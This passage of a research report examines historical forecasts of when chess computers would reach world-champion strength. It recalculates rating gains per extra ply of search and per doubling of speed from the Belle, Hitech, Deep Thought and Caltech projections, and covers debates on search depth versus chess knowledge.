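
The historical gains are hard to divide between hardware and software because improvements in the two often arrived together. Newborn, quoted by ChessBase, credited iterative deepening (searching to one ply, then two, then three) with taking programs from weak class A, or about 1800, to almost master level within a year or two. Berliner credited the Cyber 176 with the Northwestern program's sudden rise to about 1900. These accounts cover much of the same decade and overlapping parts of the rating scale. Faster hardware could also change how a program worked. Blitz, the forerunner of Cray Blitz, originally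 discarded some moves without searching them. According to Marsland, the Cray supercomputer was fast enough for Blitz's programmers to drop this risky shortcut and still keep much of the chess knowledge that was slow to compute.

Hitech is the closest case to a test with fixed hardware. Its rating rose from 2150 in 1985 to 2413 in 1990 with no increase in speed, according to its developer (Berliner, 1990, *Aegon Tournament 1990; Hitech best overall*). It gained 263 points, about 53 a year, and so kept up with the calendar trend through software alone. At 100 points per doubling of speed, the same gain would have needed hardware about six times as fast.

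Berliner took this as proof that chess knowledge mattered. Hsu, who had designed Deep Thought's chips, disagreed in the same discussion. He argued that 2413 was about the rating to expect from Hitech's speed alone, and that Deep Thought slowed to Hitech's speed might also play at only 2400. His own rule of 200 points for a six-fold change in speed supports that estimate, since subtracting 200 from Deep Thought's performance of just over 2600 gives about 2400. On this view, Hitech had at first played below the strength its hardware allowed and was catching up.

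Berliner replied that commercial machines were at least ten times slower than Hitech and should have been rated only around 2100 if speed were all that counted. Hsu largely accepted this point, estimating that the best commercial programs were about 300 points stronger than the best academic ones would be at the same speed. By his rule, 300 points corresponds to one and a half plies, or nearly 15 times the speed. A difference that large between programs of the same year makes it hard to read the rating gain per doubling of speed from any chart that mixes commercial and academic programs.

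Money and special-purpose chips also disturbed the speed trend. The speeds in the table doubled about every 11 months from MacHack VI to Belle in 1980, but only about every three and a half years from Belle to Deep Thought in 1988. Cost was a poor guide to speed. Deep Thought's predecessor, ChipTest, contained parts worth at most about $1,000, and a government agency had paid for making the chips. Hsu and colleagues report that ChipTest searched at least 400,000 positions a second in 1987, four times as many as Cray Blitz on its supercomputer. Despite these uneven hardware gains, the best rating rose by about 48 points a year up to 1983 and 47 a year from then to 1990.

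The slope of a calendar plot includes all of these influences, so a forecaster does not have to separate them. The 2008 jump in the Swedish ratings is a later example. The testers introduced faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, appeared, and AI Impacts concludes that both probably contributed. A plot against year shows only the combined gain, whereas in a plot against speed, some of Rybka's improvement would appear to come from faster processors.

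Errors in the ratings themselves affect both plots. Hitech's results from August 1987 to the summer of 1988 covered just 52 games, mostly against players rated below 2400. It scored 15–0 against opponents below master level, but only one point in eight games against players from the US top 50. Ratings from short events could also differ greatly from official ones. At the 1990 Aegon tournament, Hitech scored five points out of six, for a performance rating of about 2690 on the US scale, almost 280 points above its official rating.

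Hitech's opponents also changed. Its rating reached 2359 by July 1986, and Berliner attributed much of the rise to careless play by people who did not take the machine seriously. By 1988 about a third of players were using their right to refuse a game against a computer, and he judged that about 80 percent of the rest had prepared well. Some had studied every Hitech game they could find. Hitech took two years to gain its next 46 points. A machine's rating could therefore stall while its play improved, and a plot of ratings against either speed or year would show this as slower progress.

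The line of ratings against year runs through the best machine so far at each point, so it cannot fall, and a weak successor such as Cray Blitz barely affects it. Its forecast depends on someone continuing to produce stronger machines at the old pace, through whatever mixture of chips, software and funding that takes. It does not account for one team suddenly making its hardware a thousand times faster, so designers had to go back to the rating gain per doubling of speed to estimate the effect of such a jump.

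## Projections of a champion-level machine from planned hardware

To forecast how well a planned machine would play, a designer needed a starting rating and three assumptions: how many points extra speed would add, how much faster the new hardware would be, and when it would be ready. Any of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others were right. The extra speed might add few points, for example, or the hardware might arrive years late. Four projections from the period include enough figures to recalculate, although some leave an assumption unstated.

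### From 1800 to 2700

In *The Game of Chess* (1989), Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, and Jonathan Schaeffer reconstructed how the challenge of building a champion-level machine had looked in the mid-1970s. A strong program then played at about 1800 and a world champion at about 2700. If each extra ply of search added 250 points, closing the 900-point gap would take 3.6 plies, or about four. They estimated that this would require a 4,000-fold increase in speed.

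That figure implies that each ply took about eight times as much work as the one before, since 8⁴ is 4,096. Programs of the 1980s needed only five or six times as much. A higher factor is plausible for older programs if they ordered their moves badly. With a factor of 5.5, searching four plies deeper requires a 915-fold speed-up, and searching 3.6 plies deeper requires a 463-fold speed-up. Estimates of the required speed-up can therefore differ almost ninefold, even when they use the same ratings and gain per ply.

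If computers double in speed every two years, a 4,000-fold speed-up takes 24 years, and a program rated 1800 in 1975 reaches 2700 in 1999. A 463-fold speed-up takes just under 18 years, which moves the date to about 1993.

Simon and Schaeffer also gave a later figure of only 100 points per ply above 2200. At that rate, the first 400 points still take 1.6 plies, but the remaining 500 take five plies instead of two. The table uses unrounded plies, so its first row is lower than the original 4,000-fold estimate.

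| Assumed gain | Plies needed | Speed-up at 8 times the work per ply | Speed-up at 5.5 times the work per ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 points per ply throughout | 3.6 | 1,800 | 460 |
| 250 points up to 2200, then 100 | 6.6 | 910,000 | 77,000 |

The three additional plies require 512 times the speed in one column and 166 times in the other. If speed doubles every two years, they delay the result by 18 years in the first case and 15 in the second.

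Putting 2700 on the US scale raises the target by 100 points. At 250 points per ply, this requires another 0.4 ply of search, or about twice the speed. At 100 points per ply, it requires another full ply, or 5.5 to eight times the speed.

### Thompson's 12 or 13 plies

Thompson started with Belle, which searched eight full plies, and estimated that 12 or 13 would be enough for world-class play. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, he said Belle's rating was probably 2300. He also said that a 12- or 13-ply machine would compete for the world title but might not win it.

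He did not say what gain per ply he had assumed, but it can be estimated from the other numbers. Going from 2300 to 2800 in four or five plies requires a gain of 125 or 100 points per ply, respectively. If the target was Kasparov's strength on the US scale, about 2900, the required gain is 150 or 120. All of these are far below the 246 points per ply implied by the gain of 100 points per doubling that he remembered. At that rate, Belle would have reached 2800 with about ten plies, and a 12-ply version would have been rated nearly 3300.

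The estimate therefore makes sense as a projection that uses a smaller rating gain per ply, and it is consistent with the 120 points that Belle's ninth ply added in the 1983 experiment. Thompson may also have wanted a margin for error, since he described the calculation as very rough.

The speed needed to search 12 or 13 plies is uncertain because it depends on how much faster a machine must be to search each extra ply. Belle examined 160,000 positions a second. Gillogly found that his program TECH needed 25 times the speed to search two more plies, or five times per ply. The table shows how the required speed changes over the usual range of factors.

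| Work per extra ply | Speed for 12 plies, positions per second | Speed for 13 plies, positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 100 million | 500 million |
| 5.5 times | 146 million | 805 million |
| 6 times | 207 million | 1.2 billion |

The highest figure is more than 12 times the lowest. Deep Blue later sustained 200 million positions a second, which is near the lower end of the range.

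Thompson gives no date for the estimate in his oral history. If each ply takes 5.5 times the work, the speed-up from Belle is 9.8 to 12.3 doublings, which would take about 20 to 25 years at one doubling every two years. Counting from 1980 gives a date between 2000 and 2005. In November 1981, mclure reported that Thompson expected a slightly longer wait of 25 to 30 years.

These remarks should not be treated as a single forecast. Thompson recalled the 12 or 13 plies in 2005, more than 20 years after making the calculation. In December 1981 Gillogly had attributed to him a practical limit of 11 plies, which would have left a machine one or two plies short of world class. Thompson may have changed his mind about the limit, or about how much depth a champion-level machine needed.

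### Deep Thought as a starting point

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, Hsu recalled seeing a fast chess machine as a graduate student and wondering what would happen if it ran 1,000 times faster. He did not know whether the idea would work. In his 1999 article on Deep Blue's chips, he similarly described one of Deep Thought's original goals as speeding up a machine like Belle a thousandfold.

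Belle also provided the basic circuit design. In June 1985 Hsu concluded that he could fit a version of Belle's move generator onto a single chip. He spent six months designing, simulating and laying out the chip, then waited four months for working copies. According to Hsu and colleagues, the chip could process up to two million moves a second, ten times as many as Hitech's array of 64 chips.

The complete machine was much slower than its chip. When Thomas Anantharaman, another student, connected the chip to his simple chess program on a workstation, the program ran about five times faster but reached only 50,000 positions a second. The team then built ChipTest, whose hardware searched the later plies itself instead of returning to the workstation after each move. ChipTest was eight to ten times as fast as the earlier setup.

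Deep Thought had 250 chips, including two chess processors, on one circuit board. The processors had little more raw speed than ChipTest's, but better control of the search made them 30 percent more efficient. Separate circuits scored piece placement, pawn structure, passed pawns and the arrangement of pawns and rooks on files. A program on a workstation managed the search.

The team had little chess knowledge to build in by hand, so it tuned the evaluation function automatically. It collected 900 master games and looked for weights that made the machine's choices agree with the masters' moves. One method changed a single weight at a time, searched every position to five or six plies, and kept the change if the machine agreed with the masters more often. Optimising all 120 or so weights this way would have taken years. Andreas Nowatzyk devised a faster method that assumed a position a grandmaster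 chose was better than the alternatives, and adjusted all the weights together in a few days. The tuned function was about as good as the hand-tuned functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but the team thought the best commercial programs still had better ones.

Deep Thought had its best-known early result at Long Beach, California, in November 1988, when it beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first with the grandmaster Tony Miles. A forecaster could start from its official rating of 2552, its performance rating of just over 2600, or the figure above 2650 that Hsu's 1999 article gives for 25 consecutive games.

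These ratings differ by up to 100 points, or about half a ply under the team's own rule. They also came mostly from single tournament games, which made it harder to forecast Deep Thought's successor in a title match. In a later talk on Deep Blue's chips, Hsu said that Deep Thought was a tournament grandmaster but not a match grandmaster, because strong players in a serious match learn from a computer's mistakes and exploit them.

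### A billion positions a second

Hsu presented the plan for a much faster machine at a workshop in Orlando, Florida, in late 1988. According to Marsland's *Workshop report on "New Technologies for Chess"*, Hsu was convinced that a complete chess machine on one chip could search three million positions a second. A thousand such processors working in parallel would be 300 times as fast as one, searching 900 million positions a second.

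Hsu argued from two milestones that the planned hardware would be enough. Belle had won the Fredkin prize for reaching master level, a rating of about 2200, while searching 160,000 positions a second. Deep Thought had reached the grandmaster standard for the next Fredkin prize, a rating of 2500, at 700,000 positions a second. Hsu asked how much more it could possibly take to beat the world champion.

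The two speeds differ by a factor of 4.4, or 2.1 doublings, so the 300-point difference is about 140 points per doubling. If that rate had continued, another 4.4-fold speed-up would have taken Deep Thought from 2500 to 2800. It would then have been searching about three million positions a second, the planned speed of a single chip.

But some of the 300-point difference came from Deep Thought's better software. At 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, the extra speed accounts for only 165 points. In the talk, Hsu said that openings, evaluation and the conversion of advantages into won endgames also needed work, and he expected further gains from search extensions. The audience debated when, or whether, computers would match the best humans and reached no consensus, though Marsland recorded "a sense of inevitability".

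Chess for All Ages' *Deep Thought/Blue in Early 1990s* (2015) quotes a Usenet report of 1 November 1989 on Kasparov's visit to Harvard. An IBM representative there announced that members of the Deep Thought team would build a machine that searched a billion moves a second to challenge Kasparov.

The full projection appeared in *Scientific American* in October 1990. Hsu and colleagues predicted that the new machine would be at least 1,000 times as fast as Deep Thought and would search 14 or 15 plies in most positions. They gave its expected rating as 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record. Their rule was 200 points per ply, with each ply taking six times the work:

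extra plies = log(1,000) / log(6) = 3.9

rating gain = 3.9 × 200 = about 780 points

From a starting rating of 2600, this gives 3380. Using the exact ratio of a billion positions a second to Deep Thought's 750,000 raises the speed-up to 1,333, which gives 4.0 extra plies and a rating just over 3400.

Most of the projected gain depended on parallel search. The new chip would be about four times as fast as Deep Thought, adding 0.8 of a ply, or 155 rating points. Using 1,000 chips would make the search another 300 times as fast, adding 3.2 plies, or 637 points. The speedup is less than 1,000-fold because, in alpha-beta search, the result of searching one move often lets the program skip much of the next. Processors that start on the next move too early do unnecessary work, and those that wait are idle.

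The plan assumed that 70 percent of the chips' combined power would be lost. Jean-Marc Alliot, a French reader of the article, still asked on Usenet whether speed would keep rising in proportion to the number of processors, or whether messages between them would slow the system. Halving the parallel gain from 300-fold to 150-fold would have lowered the projected rating by 77 points, which is small compared with the predicted lead of 500.

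### How literally the team took 3400

Alliot's post, *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)* (1990), also includes a translation of Pierre Nolot's commentary from the French edition of the magazine. Nolot pointed out that a machine rated 3400 should do far more than threaten the champion. Taking Kasparov's rating as 2800, he calculated that the machine would score about 24 points in a 25-game match. The Elo formula gives the same result, and it gives 23.7 points for the team's smaller rating gap of 500.

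The article made the much weaker claim that speed alone would let the machine mount a serious challenge, and that other planned improvements would enable it to win. Nolot called this a logical mistake. Two days after Alliot's post, Hsu answered that the 3400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

A machine could seriously challenge Kasparov with a gain of much less than 200 points per ply. On the US scale, matching him meant rising from 2600 to about 2900. A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings, so 30 points per doubling would have been enough. If each extra ply requires a sixfold speed-up, that is about 78 points per ply, less than 40 percent of the published figure. Hsu could therefore doubt the 3400 projection and still believe that the machine would be strong enough. In the newsgroup discussion that Berliner had started that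 May, Hsu wrote that he believed "speed alone is enough" but that it should not be the only emphasis, while Berliner drew the opposite conclusion from Hitech.

Nolot also questioned the assumed rating gain. He argued that tactics decide games between weaker players but strategy matters much more at the top, and that Deep Thought had no strategic ability. If so, deeper search would add fewer points against Kasparov than it had against masters. Kasparov similarly accepted that a machine searching a billion positions a second might beat most grandmasters, though not himself or Karpov. Alliot disagreed with Nolot about the likely result, because he thought even world champions made enough tactical mistakes for a faster Deep Thought to beat them within a few years.

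There was little direct evidence to settle this. In October 1989 an experimental six-processor version of Deep Thought, searching more than two million positions a second, lost both games of an exhibition match against Kasparov. By the team's rule, the extra speed should have raised its rating from 2600 to about 2710. A player rated 190 points below an opponent should score about half a point in two games, so losing both was not very surprising. The experimental software also had defects, and the team went back to two processors for a game against Karpov the following February.

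Hsu and colleagues expected the new machine to play its first game in 1992 and thought it might beat the champion that year. With ordinary progress in computing, which doubled speed every two years, a thousandfold speed-up would have taken 20 years. The team hoped to avoid most of that wait by using many chips at once.

Hsu's first chip had taken ten months to go from project start to working copies, which may have made two years seem reasonable. But that chip only generated moves, while the new one also had to evaluate positions and control the search. The team also needed a parallel system to connect a thousand of the new chips. In a later talk, Hsu dated the main work on the new chip from 1992 and its first release to 1995. The delay doesn't show whether the estimate of 200 points per ply was right.

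### The Caltech estimate

Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, presents a forecast from Caltech, where Ed Felten and a colleague had written a parallel chess program called Waycool. The forecast takes Deep Thought as the best computer player of 1990 and estimates how strong a machine could become within five years using existing techniques. It puts Deep Thought's speed at 500,000 positions a second, lower than the Deep Thought team's own figure.

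The forecast multiplies this speed by 30 for better chips and by 250 for parallel search:

500,000 × 30 × 250 = 3.75 billion positions a second

The factor of 30 is based on the assumption that chip speed doubles every year for five years, which gives 32. The factor of 250 is based on an assumed 1,000 or so processors, each an updated Deep Thought. Multiplied together, the two factors give a 7,500-fold speed-up, almost six times the increase Hsu's team planned.

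Waycool's results were the basis for the parallel gain. At the Orlando workshop, Felten had reported a 105-fold speed-up with 250 processors and a 170-fold speed-up with 512. Doubling the number of processors made the search about 1.6 times as fast. If another doubling had the same effect, 1,000 processors would give a speed-up of roughly 270, close to the 250 in the forecast.

The reported speed-ups were probably too high. According to Marsland, other participants objected that Felten had compared many processors, each with its own memory, to one processor with only a single unit of memory. A chess program uses memory to store positions it has already searched, so some of the gain came from the additional memory. The objectors wanted the single processor to have as much memory as the whole multiprocessor system.

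Robinson also warns that communication between processors would have to become much faster than on the nCUBE-1, the parallel computer that Caltech had used. This would require hardware designed for chess. Nobody knew how much faster communication could become, or how well the search would work if communication didn't keep up with the processors.

The forecast assumes a much smaller gain from speed, only 40 points per doubling above 2500. A 7,500-fold speed-up is 12.9 doublings, which would add 515 points. A machine starting at 2500 would therefore reach 3015, or "somewhere near 3000" in Robinson's words.

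Robinson describes the figure of 40 points per doubling as a naive extrapolation of Thompson's results and cites the 1982 experiment. The gain did not decline with depth in those games, so they do not support such a low figure. The 1983 ratings support it better, because the ninth ply added the equivalent of 49 points per doubling, and the tenth would have added 38 if the decline had continued at its average rate. With an effective branching factor of 5.5, 40 points per doubling is 98 points per ply, almost exactly Simon and Schaeffer's figure for ratings above 2200.

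At this lower gain, errors in the planned speed change the projected rating relatively little. If chip speed doubled every two years instead of every year, it would increase 5.7-fold in five years instead of 30-fold, and the projected rating would fall by 96 points to about 2920. If the chips improved as planned but parallel search made the machine only 25 times as fast instead of 250, the projected rating would fall by 133 points to about 2880, close to Kasparov's strength on the US scale.

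In the forecast, a rating near 3000 is world-class strength but not proof that the machine would beat the best grandmasters. Robinson expects its style to be extremely unbalanced and says very deep positional play might defeat it. He also warns against the overconfidence that had made leading computer scientists lose consecutive bets to David Levy.

### The same machines with different gains

The two forecasts based on Deep Thought differ by about 400 points, even though the Caltech machine would have been almost four times as fast. The difference comes from the gain each team assumed. The table applies both teams' assumptions to all four sets of hardware. For the 1970s program, the lower gain applies only above 2200. The Belle figures are based on each extra ply taking 5.5 times the work.

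| Starting point | Speed-up | Rating at 200 points per sixfold speed-up | Rating at 40 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s program, 1800 | 4,000 | 2725 | 2470 |
| Belle, 2300, extended to 12 plies | 915 | 3060 | 2695 |
| Belle, 2300, extended to 13 plies | 5,033 | 3250 | 2790 |
| Deep Thought, 2600, plan of Hsu and colleagues | 1,333 | 3405 | 3015 |
| Deep Thought, 2500, Caltech plan | 7,500 | 3495 | 3015 |

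At 40 points per doubling, the plan of Hsu and colleagues gives the same rating as Caltech's, because their machine would have been slower but they started from a rating 100 points higher. Both machines would be about 115 points above Kasparov on the US scale, with an expected score of 66 percent against him. They would be favourites in a match but far from certain to win. A machine rated 3400 would be expected to score 95 percent.

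The assumed rating gain per doubling of speed has an even larger effect on the speed needed to catch Kasparov. Under the team's rule, raising the rating from 2600 to 2900 requires a machine about 15 times as fast as Deep Thought, searching 11 million positions a second. At 40 points per doubling, it requires one about 180 times as fast, searching 136 million. Starting from Deep Thought's official rating of 2552 instead of 2600 raises these speeds to 17 million and 312 million. The planned speed of a billion positions a second exceeds all of these, so the team had reason to expect a serious challenge even if its rule greatly overestimated the gain.

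However, 40 points per doubling assumes a constant gain above 2500. If the first extra ply instead adds 98 points and each later ply adds 23 percent less than the one before, the plan of Hsu and colleagues gives a rating of about 2890, slightly below Kasparov's, and the Caltech plan gives about 2820. The 23 percent figure is the average decline in the 1983 ratings. At that rate of decline, no increase in speed could add more than about 435 points in total to either starting rating. Belle's self-play games had stopped at nine plies, and Deep Thought searched only 10 or 11, so in 1990 nobody had measured the gain at the 14 or 15 plies planned for the new machine.

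## Experiments on whether depth can replace chess knowledge

The projections from planned hardware assumed faster machines and deeper search, but no improvement in how the machines judged positions. The Hitech team tested whether extra depth could make up for weak chess knowledge, and published the results in 1990 as *Measuring the Performance Potential of Chess Programs*. The paper has four authors. According to *HITECH Becomes First Computer Senior Master*, Berliner supplied the machine's pattern knowledge, Carl Ebeling built the special-purpose hardware, Gordon Goetsch wrote most of the system software, and Murray Campbell worked on the openings and the search.

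### Hitech against Lotech

Hitech kept its chess knowledge in a component called the Oracle, which ran on a Sun workstation. About five boards of custom hardware did the searching and evaluating. They handled some 175,000 positions a second according to the Chess Programming Wiki, or 120,000 according to Hsu and colleagues. Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, wrote in a 1996 newsgroup thread started by Uski that the team made a second program, Lotech, by removing most of the knowledge.

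Hitech and Lotech each played at six fixed depths, from four to nine plies, which made 12 versions. Heinz reports a round robin of 1,056 games, with 16 games in each match. That makes 66 matches, the number needed for every version to play every other, so versions of the same program also played each other.

| Type of match | Matches | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Hitech v Hitech | 15 | 240 |
| Lotech v Lotech | 15 | 240 |
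| Hitech v Lotech, equal depth | 6 | 96 |
| Hitech v Lotech, Lotech deeper | 15 | 240 |
| Hitech v Lotech, Hitech deeper | 15 | 240 |

The last three rows show games of a kind that Belle's experiments did not include. These games rated a program with chess knowledge and one with little or none on the same scale, so the value of an extra ply of search could be compared directly with the value of knowledge.

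Hitech gained an average of 195 rating points per extra ply of search, and Lotech gained 232. From four plies to nine, Hitech gained 975 points in total and Lotech gained 1,160, so Lotech's rating deficit against Hitech shrank by about 185 points.

The averages also imply that depth could outweigh knowledge somewhere in this range. Lotech searching nine plies was stronger than Hitech searching four, unless the missing knowledge was worth more than 1,160 points at four plies. That would not have been surprising, since a four-ply program overlooks simple combinations. The disagreement was about programs that already searched deeply.

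### Tactical sufficiency

The case for chess knowledge rests on the idea of tactical sufficiency, which a program reaches when it searches deeply enough to find most of the combinations that decide games at its level. Until then, searching an extra ply helps more than any refinement of the evaluation function because it stops the program from losing pieces. As the search goes deeper still, each extra ply reveals fewer decisive tactics, and more games depend on which program evaluates quiet positions better.

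Suppose two programs both search eight plies, but only one has an evaluation function that penalizes isolated pawns. The other lets one of its pawns become isolated and loses it 20 moves later. A nine-ply search would not have detected the loss either, because it was 40 plies away.

Berliner thought a program needed enough search depth to survive tactically, and then needed knowledge to improve further. In 1988 he wrote that a machine would probably remain inferior to any class of players who could outsearch it, and that players rated above 2500 could still outsearch Hitech.

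According to the 1990 paper's abstract, which Regan quotes, once a certain knowledge gap has opened, it "cannot be overcome by small increments in searching depth", and deeper search without more knowledge would not produce world-championship chess "in any foreseeable time". The abstract also includes a warning that projections had "time and again been found to overestimate the actual gain".

The warning fits Belle's ninth ply, which added 120 points, compared with about 200 under the usual rule. It fits the Hitech experiment less well, since Lotech averaged 232 points per ply and Hitech 195.

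The search needed to close a knowledge gap depends on the size of the gap and on how much each extra ply adds. The table compares Lotech's average gain per ply with the gain from Belle's ninth ply, assuming that each extra ply takes 5.5 times the work.

| Knowledge gap in rating points | Extra plies and speed at 232 points per ply | Extra plies and speed at 120 points per ply |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 plies, 2 times the speed | 0.8 plies, 4 times |
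| 300 | 1.3 plies, 9 times | 2.5 plies, 71 times |
| 600 | 2.6 plies, 82 times | 5 plies, 5,000 times |

If "small" means one ply, the claim holds for any gap above 232 points in the middle column and above 120 in the last. This follows almost directly from the figures, and a supporter of speed could accept it. The claim becomes much stronger if gains keep shrinking as Belle's did in 1983, because all the plies beyond the ninth could then add at most 410 points in total.

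A later amateur test, described by CRoberson in *chess knowledge vs. search depth*, examined a large difference in search depth. The chess engine Telepath first played five other engines and scored 20 points out of 40. A copy without positional knowledge ran ten times as fast and searched three plies deeper, whereas a tenfold speed-up in the 1980s added only about 1.35 plies. Even with this extra depth, the copy was much weaker than the original.

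### How well the games support the claim

If tactical sufficiency holds, the rating gap between Hitech and Lotech should stop shrinking at some depth, and perhaps start to grow. Testing this requires comparing the gap at one depth with the gap at the next. Each match had 16 games, so the standard error is at least 87 rating points for a gap measured directly at a single depth, and more than 120 for the change between two depths. Games against the other ten versions reduce these errors, but many of those pairings were lopsided.

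The six equal-depth matches are more informative when combined. Their 96 games give a standard error of about 35 to 40 points for the average gap, which is small enough to show that a large amount of knowledge improved results.

The difference between the two average gains is also uncertain. If each average were based only on its five matches between neighbouring depths, its standard error would be about 45 points. The standard error of the difference would then be about 65 points, compared with an observed difference of 37. Heinz found possible signs of diminishing returns from six plies onwards, but no clear trend at greater depths and no statistical significance.

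Andreas Junghanns, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, went further in the 1996 thread. He would not draw any conclusion from 16-game matches, especially because one crucial data point was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly.

Another post in that thread seems to contradict the averages. Its writer, working from memory without the paper, recalled that extra depth had helped Hitech more than Lotech and gave the step from nine plies to ten as the example, but the experiment stopped at nine. If the writer was thinking of the last step tested, both accounts could be true, because Lotech could have gained more overall but less at that step. The evidence for tactical sufficiency would then come mainly from the deepest versions, where one or two unreliable data points would distort the result most.

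Junghanns's own work suggested that the worse a program's knowledge, the more it benefits from search and the later the gains begin to shrink. Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, proposed a trade-off between search and knowledge based on experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. They called the steady gains reported for chess misleading, and blamed features of chess and of chess programs.

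Heinz was not convinced that the evidence from Junghanns's group would pass rigorous statistical testing. Guid and Bratko (2007) later used a much larger sample, more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and also found that diminishing returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function.

A program with little chess knowledge is likely to gain more from faster hardware, as Lotech's average suggests, but it starts from a lower rating. Neither result supports forecasting one program's rating from the gain per ply of another with a very different evaluation function.

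### Hitech's rise and Mephisto's win

Berliner also had evidence from Hitech's tournament record, in which its rating rose from 2150 (expert) to 2413 (strong master) while its speed stayed the same. But the team did change the hardware by rebuilding the pattern recognisers, which took about a year's work and improved Hitech's play. Campbell added the singular-extension method to its search, and Berliner credited the later gains to both better knowledge and better searching.

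The timing of Hitech's gains weakens the case further. Its rating had reached 2233 by October 1985 and 2301 by December, so 151 of the 263 points came in its first year of play, partly because its opponents were careless. The other 112 points took almost four and a half years. Under Hsu's rule that each sixfold increase in speed adds 200 points, speeding up the hardware by a factor of less than three would have added as much.

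In November 1989 Mephisto, a commercial chess computer, beat Deep Thought at the North American championship. Hsu called it a difficult positional game and conceded, in a newsgroup discussion Berliner had started, that Mephisto had won "fair and square". He said the version of Deep Thought at the event was full of bugs, though the team had found the main ones by the time of that game. Berliner was harsher, saying Deep Thought had stood to lose in almost every game it played there.

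Berliner estimated that the commercial machines ran at a tenth of Hitech's speed or less, which would make Deep Thought at least 60 times as fast as Mephisto. By Hsu's rule, that speed advantage is worth about 460 points, which would give Mephisto an expected score of only 7 percent. Hsu also estimated that commercial software had a 300-point advantage, which would reduce the difference to 160 points and raise Mephisto's expected score to 28 percent, so Deep Thought's loss was not very surprising. One game is not enough to show which estimate is better, but the result fits a large software advantage better than the assumption that only speed matters.

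Hitech's record fits poorly with Hsu's figures. By Berliner's count, Hitech scored 7–1 against commercial machines between 1986 and 1989. Under Hsu's rule, a tenfold speed advantage is worth about 257 points, so a 300-point software advantage should have made the best commercial programs slightly stronger than Hitech. However, the sample is only eight games, and some of the opponents were older than the machines Hsu had in mind.

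### The case for speed

Supporters of speed replied that a deep search finds much of what a programmer would otherwise have to encode as chess knowledge. If the search shows that a pawn will be lost, the program does not need a rule to identify that pawn as weak. In *Computer Chess and Search*, Marsland took Belle's playoff win over the program Chaos at the 1980 world computer championship as evidence that deeper search more than made up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

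Deep Thought's results also suggested that speed could produce strong play. It had beaten Hitech three times and won all five of its games at the 1989 world computer championship. It had also played competitively against human grandmasters, even though its evaluation function was weaker than the best commercial ones.

Hitech had also beaten grandmasters, so Deep Thought's wins over them did not settle the argument. Hitech won a four-game match against Arnold Denker by 3½–½ in 1989. At the Aegon tournament the next spring, it beat David Bronstein, who had drawn a world championship match in 1951. Deep Thought's later results were mixed. Regan lists 2½ points from seven games at Hannover in 1991.

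The 300-point advantage of commercial software complicated extrapolations from speed. Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, asked Hsu how strong those programs would be at academic speeds, or at a thousand times those speeds. He presumed that the advantage would shrink, since adding it to the rating of a machine like Deep Thought gave about 3000. A shrinking advantage would mean that deep search replaced some of the chess knowledge. If the advantage persisted, running better software on the fast hardware might have been the quickest way to a stronger machine.

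Fast hardware could itself limit a program's chess knowledge. In the 1996 thread, John Stanback estimated that Deep Blue was 235 points stronger than a top program on a personal computer, but that its lead might fall to about 100 points because it was difficult to build an accurate evaluation function into chips. Hyatt thought the lead was nearer 300. Junghanns concluded instead that a program whose evaluation was limited in this way would gain more from searching deeper.

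### Four extra plies

Campbell co-wrote both the Hitech paper and the *Scientific American* article that projected a rating of 3400, and both appeared in the same year. They conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because the Hitech paper argued that small increases in depth could not close a knowledge gap, while the article proposed a large increase of about four plies.

The self-play results conflict with the paper's broader conclusion that depth without new knowledge would not lead to championship play in any foreseeable time. Four more plies would add about 930 points at Lotech's average gain, or 480 at the 120 points Belle gained from its ninth ply. Both figures exceed the roughly 300 points that separated Deep Thought from Kasparov on the US scale. To reach the paper's conclusion, a forecaster has to assume that gains would fall well below those measured at nine plies, or that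 self-play gains would not carry over to games against the champion.

Berliner gave a reason to expect the second in 1988, when he wrote that the very best players would keep finding weaknesses in computer play until programmers had removed most of the "chinks in the knowledge armor". Lotech's opponents were programs that did not study its games, so they could not look for weaknesses this way. Berliner's forecast of a computer champion by 1998 was consistent with his later paper, because it extrapolated a rate of progress that included improvements in knowledge.

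A direct test of the large increase would have matched Lotech at 13 plies against Hitech at nine. If a nine-ply search took three minutes, about the average time for a tournament move, a 13-ply search would have taken nearly two days.

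## Expert promises, wagers and polls

Most people who predicted when a computer would become chess champion gave an opinion rather than extrapolating from ratings or chip speeds, and a few bet money on it. Experts can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, such as how a machine plays quiet positions, but they usually give no calculation that others can check.

### Simon and Newell's ten years

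The best-known forecast came from a speech Herbert Simon gave at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), describes the content as joint work with Allen Newell, Simon's research partner. It predicts that a computer will hold the world chess title within ten years, provided the rules allow machines to compete. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* lists this as one of four ten-year predictions in the paper. The deadline was November 1967 counting from the speech, or 1968 counting from publication.

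Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had no rating trend to extrapolate when they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The first complete working chess program appeared in print only in 1958, and no machine had a rating. A chess-playing colleague, quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, believed that they had based the prediction on a program they wrote with Cliff Shaw at the RAND Corporation. He had read the articles about it and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". The Carnegie group had also found an early form of alpha-beta pruning in 1957, which made deep search look much faster, but programmers spent years learning to order moves well enough to get the full speedup.

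When the ten years ended, the best program was MacHack VI, rated about 1440, which was about 1,260 points short if champion level is 2700. In the foreword to a computer chess book that Thompson (1990) prefaced, Marsland and Schaeffer blamed the error on underestimating how complex human thought is and how hard it is to model. That explains why programs that imitated people made slow progress. It is less helpful for predicting when a machine would win, because the machines that later reached master level mostly did not imitate people.

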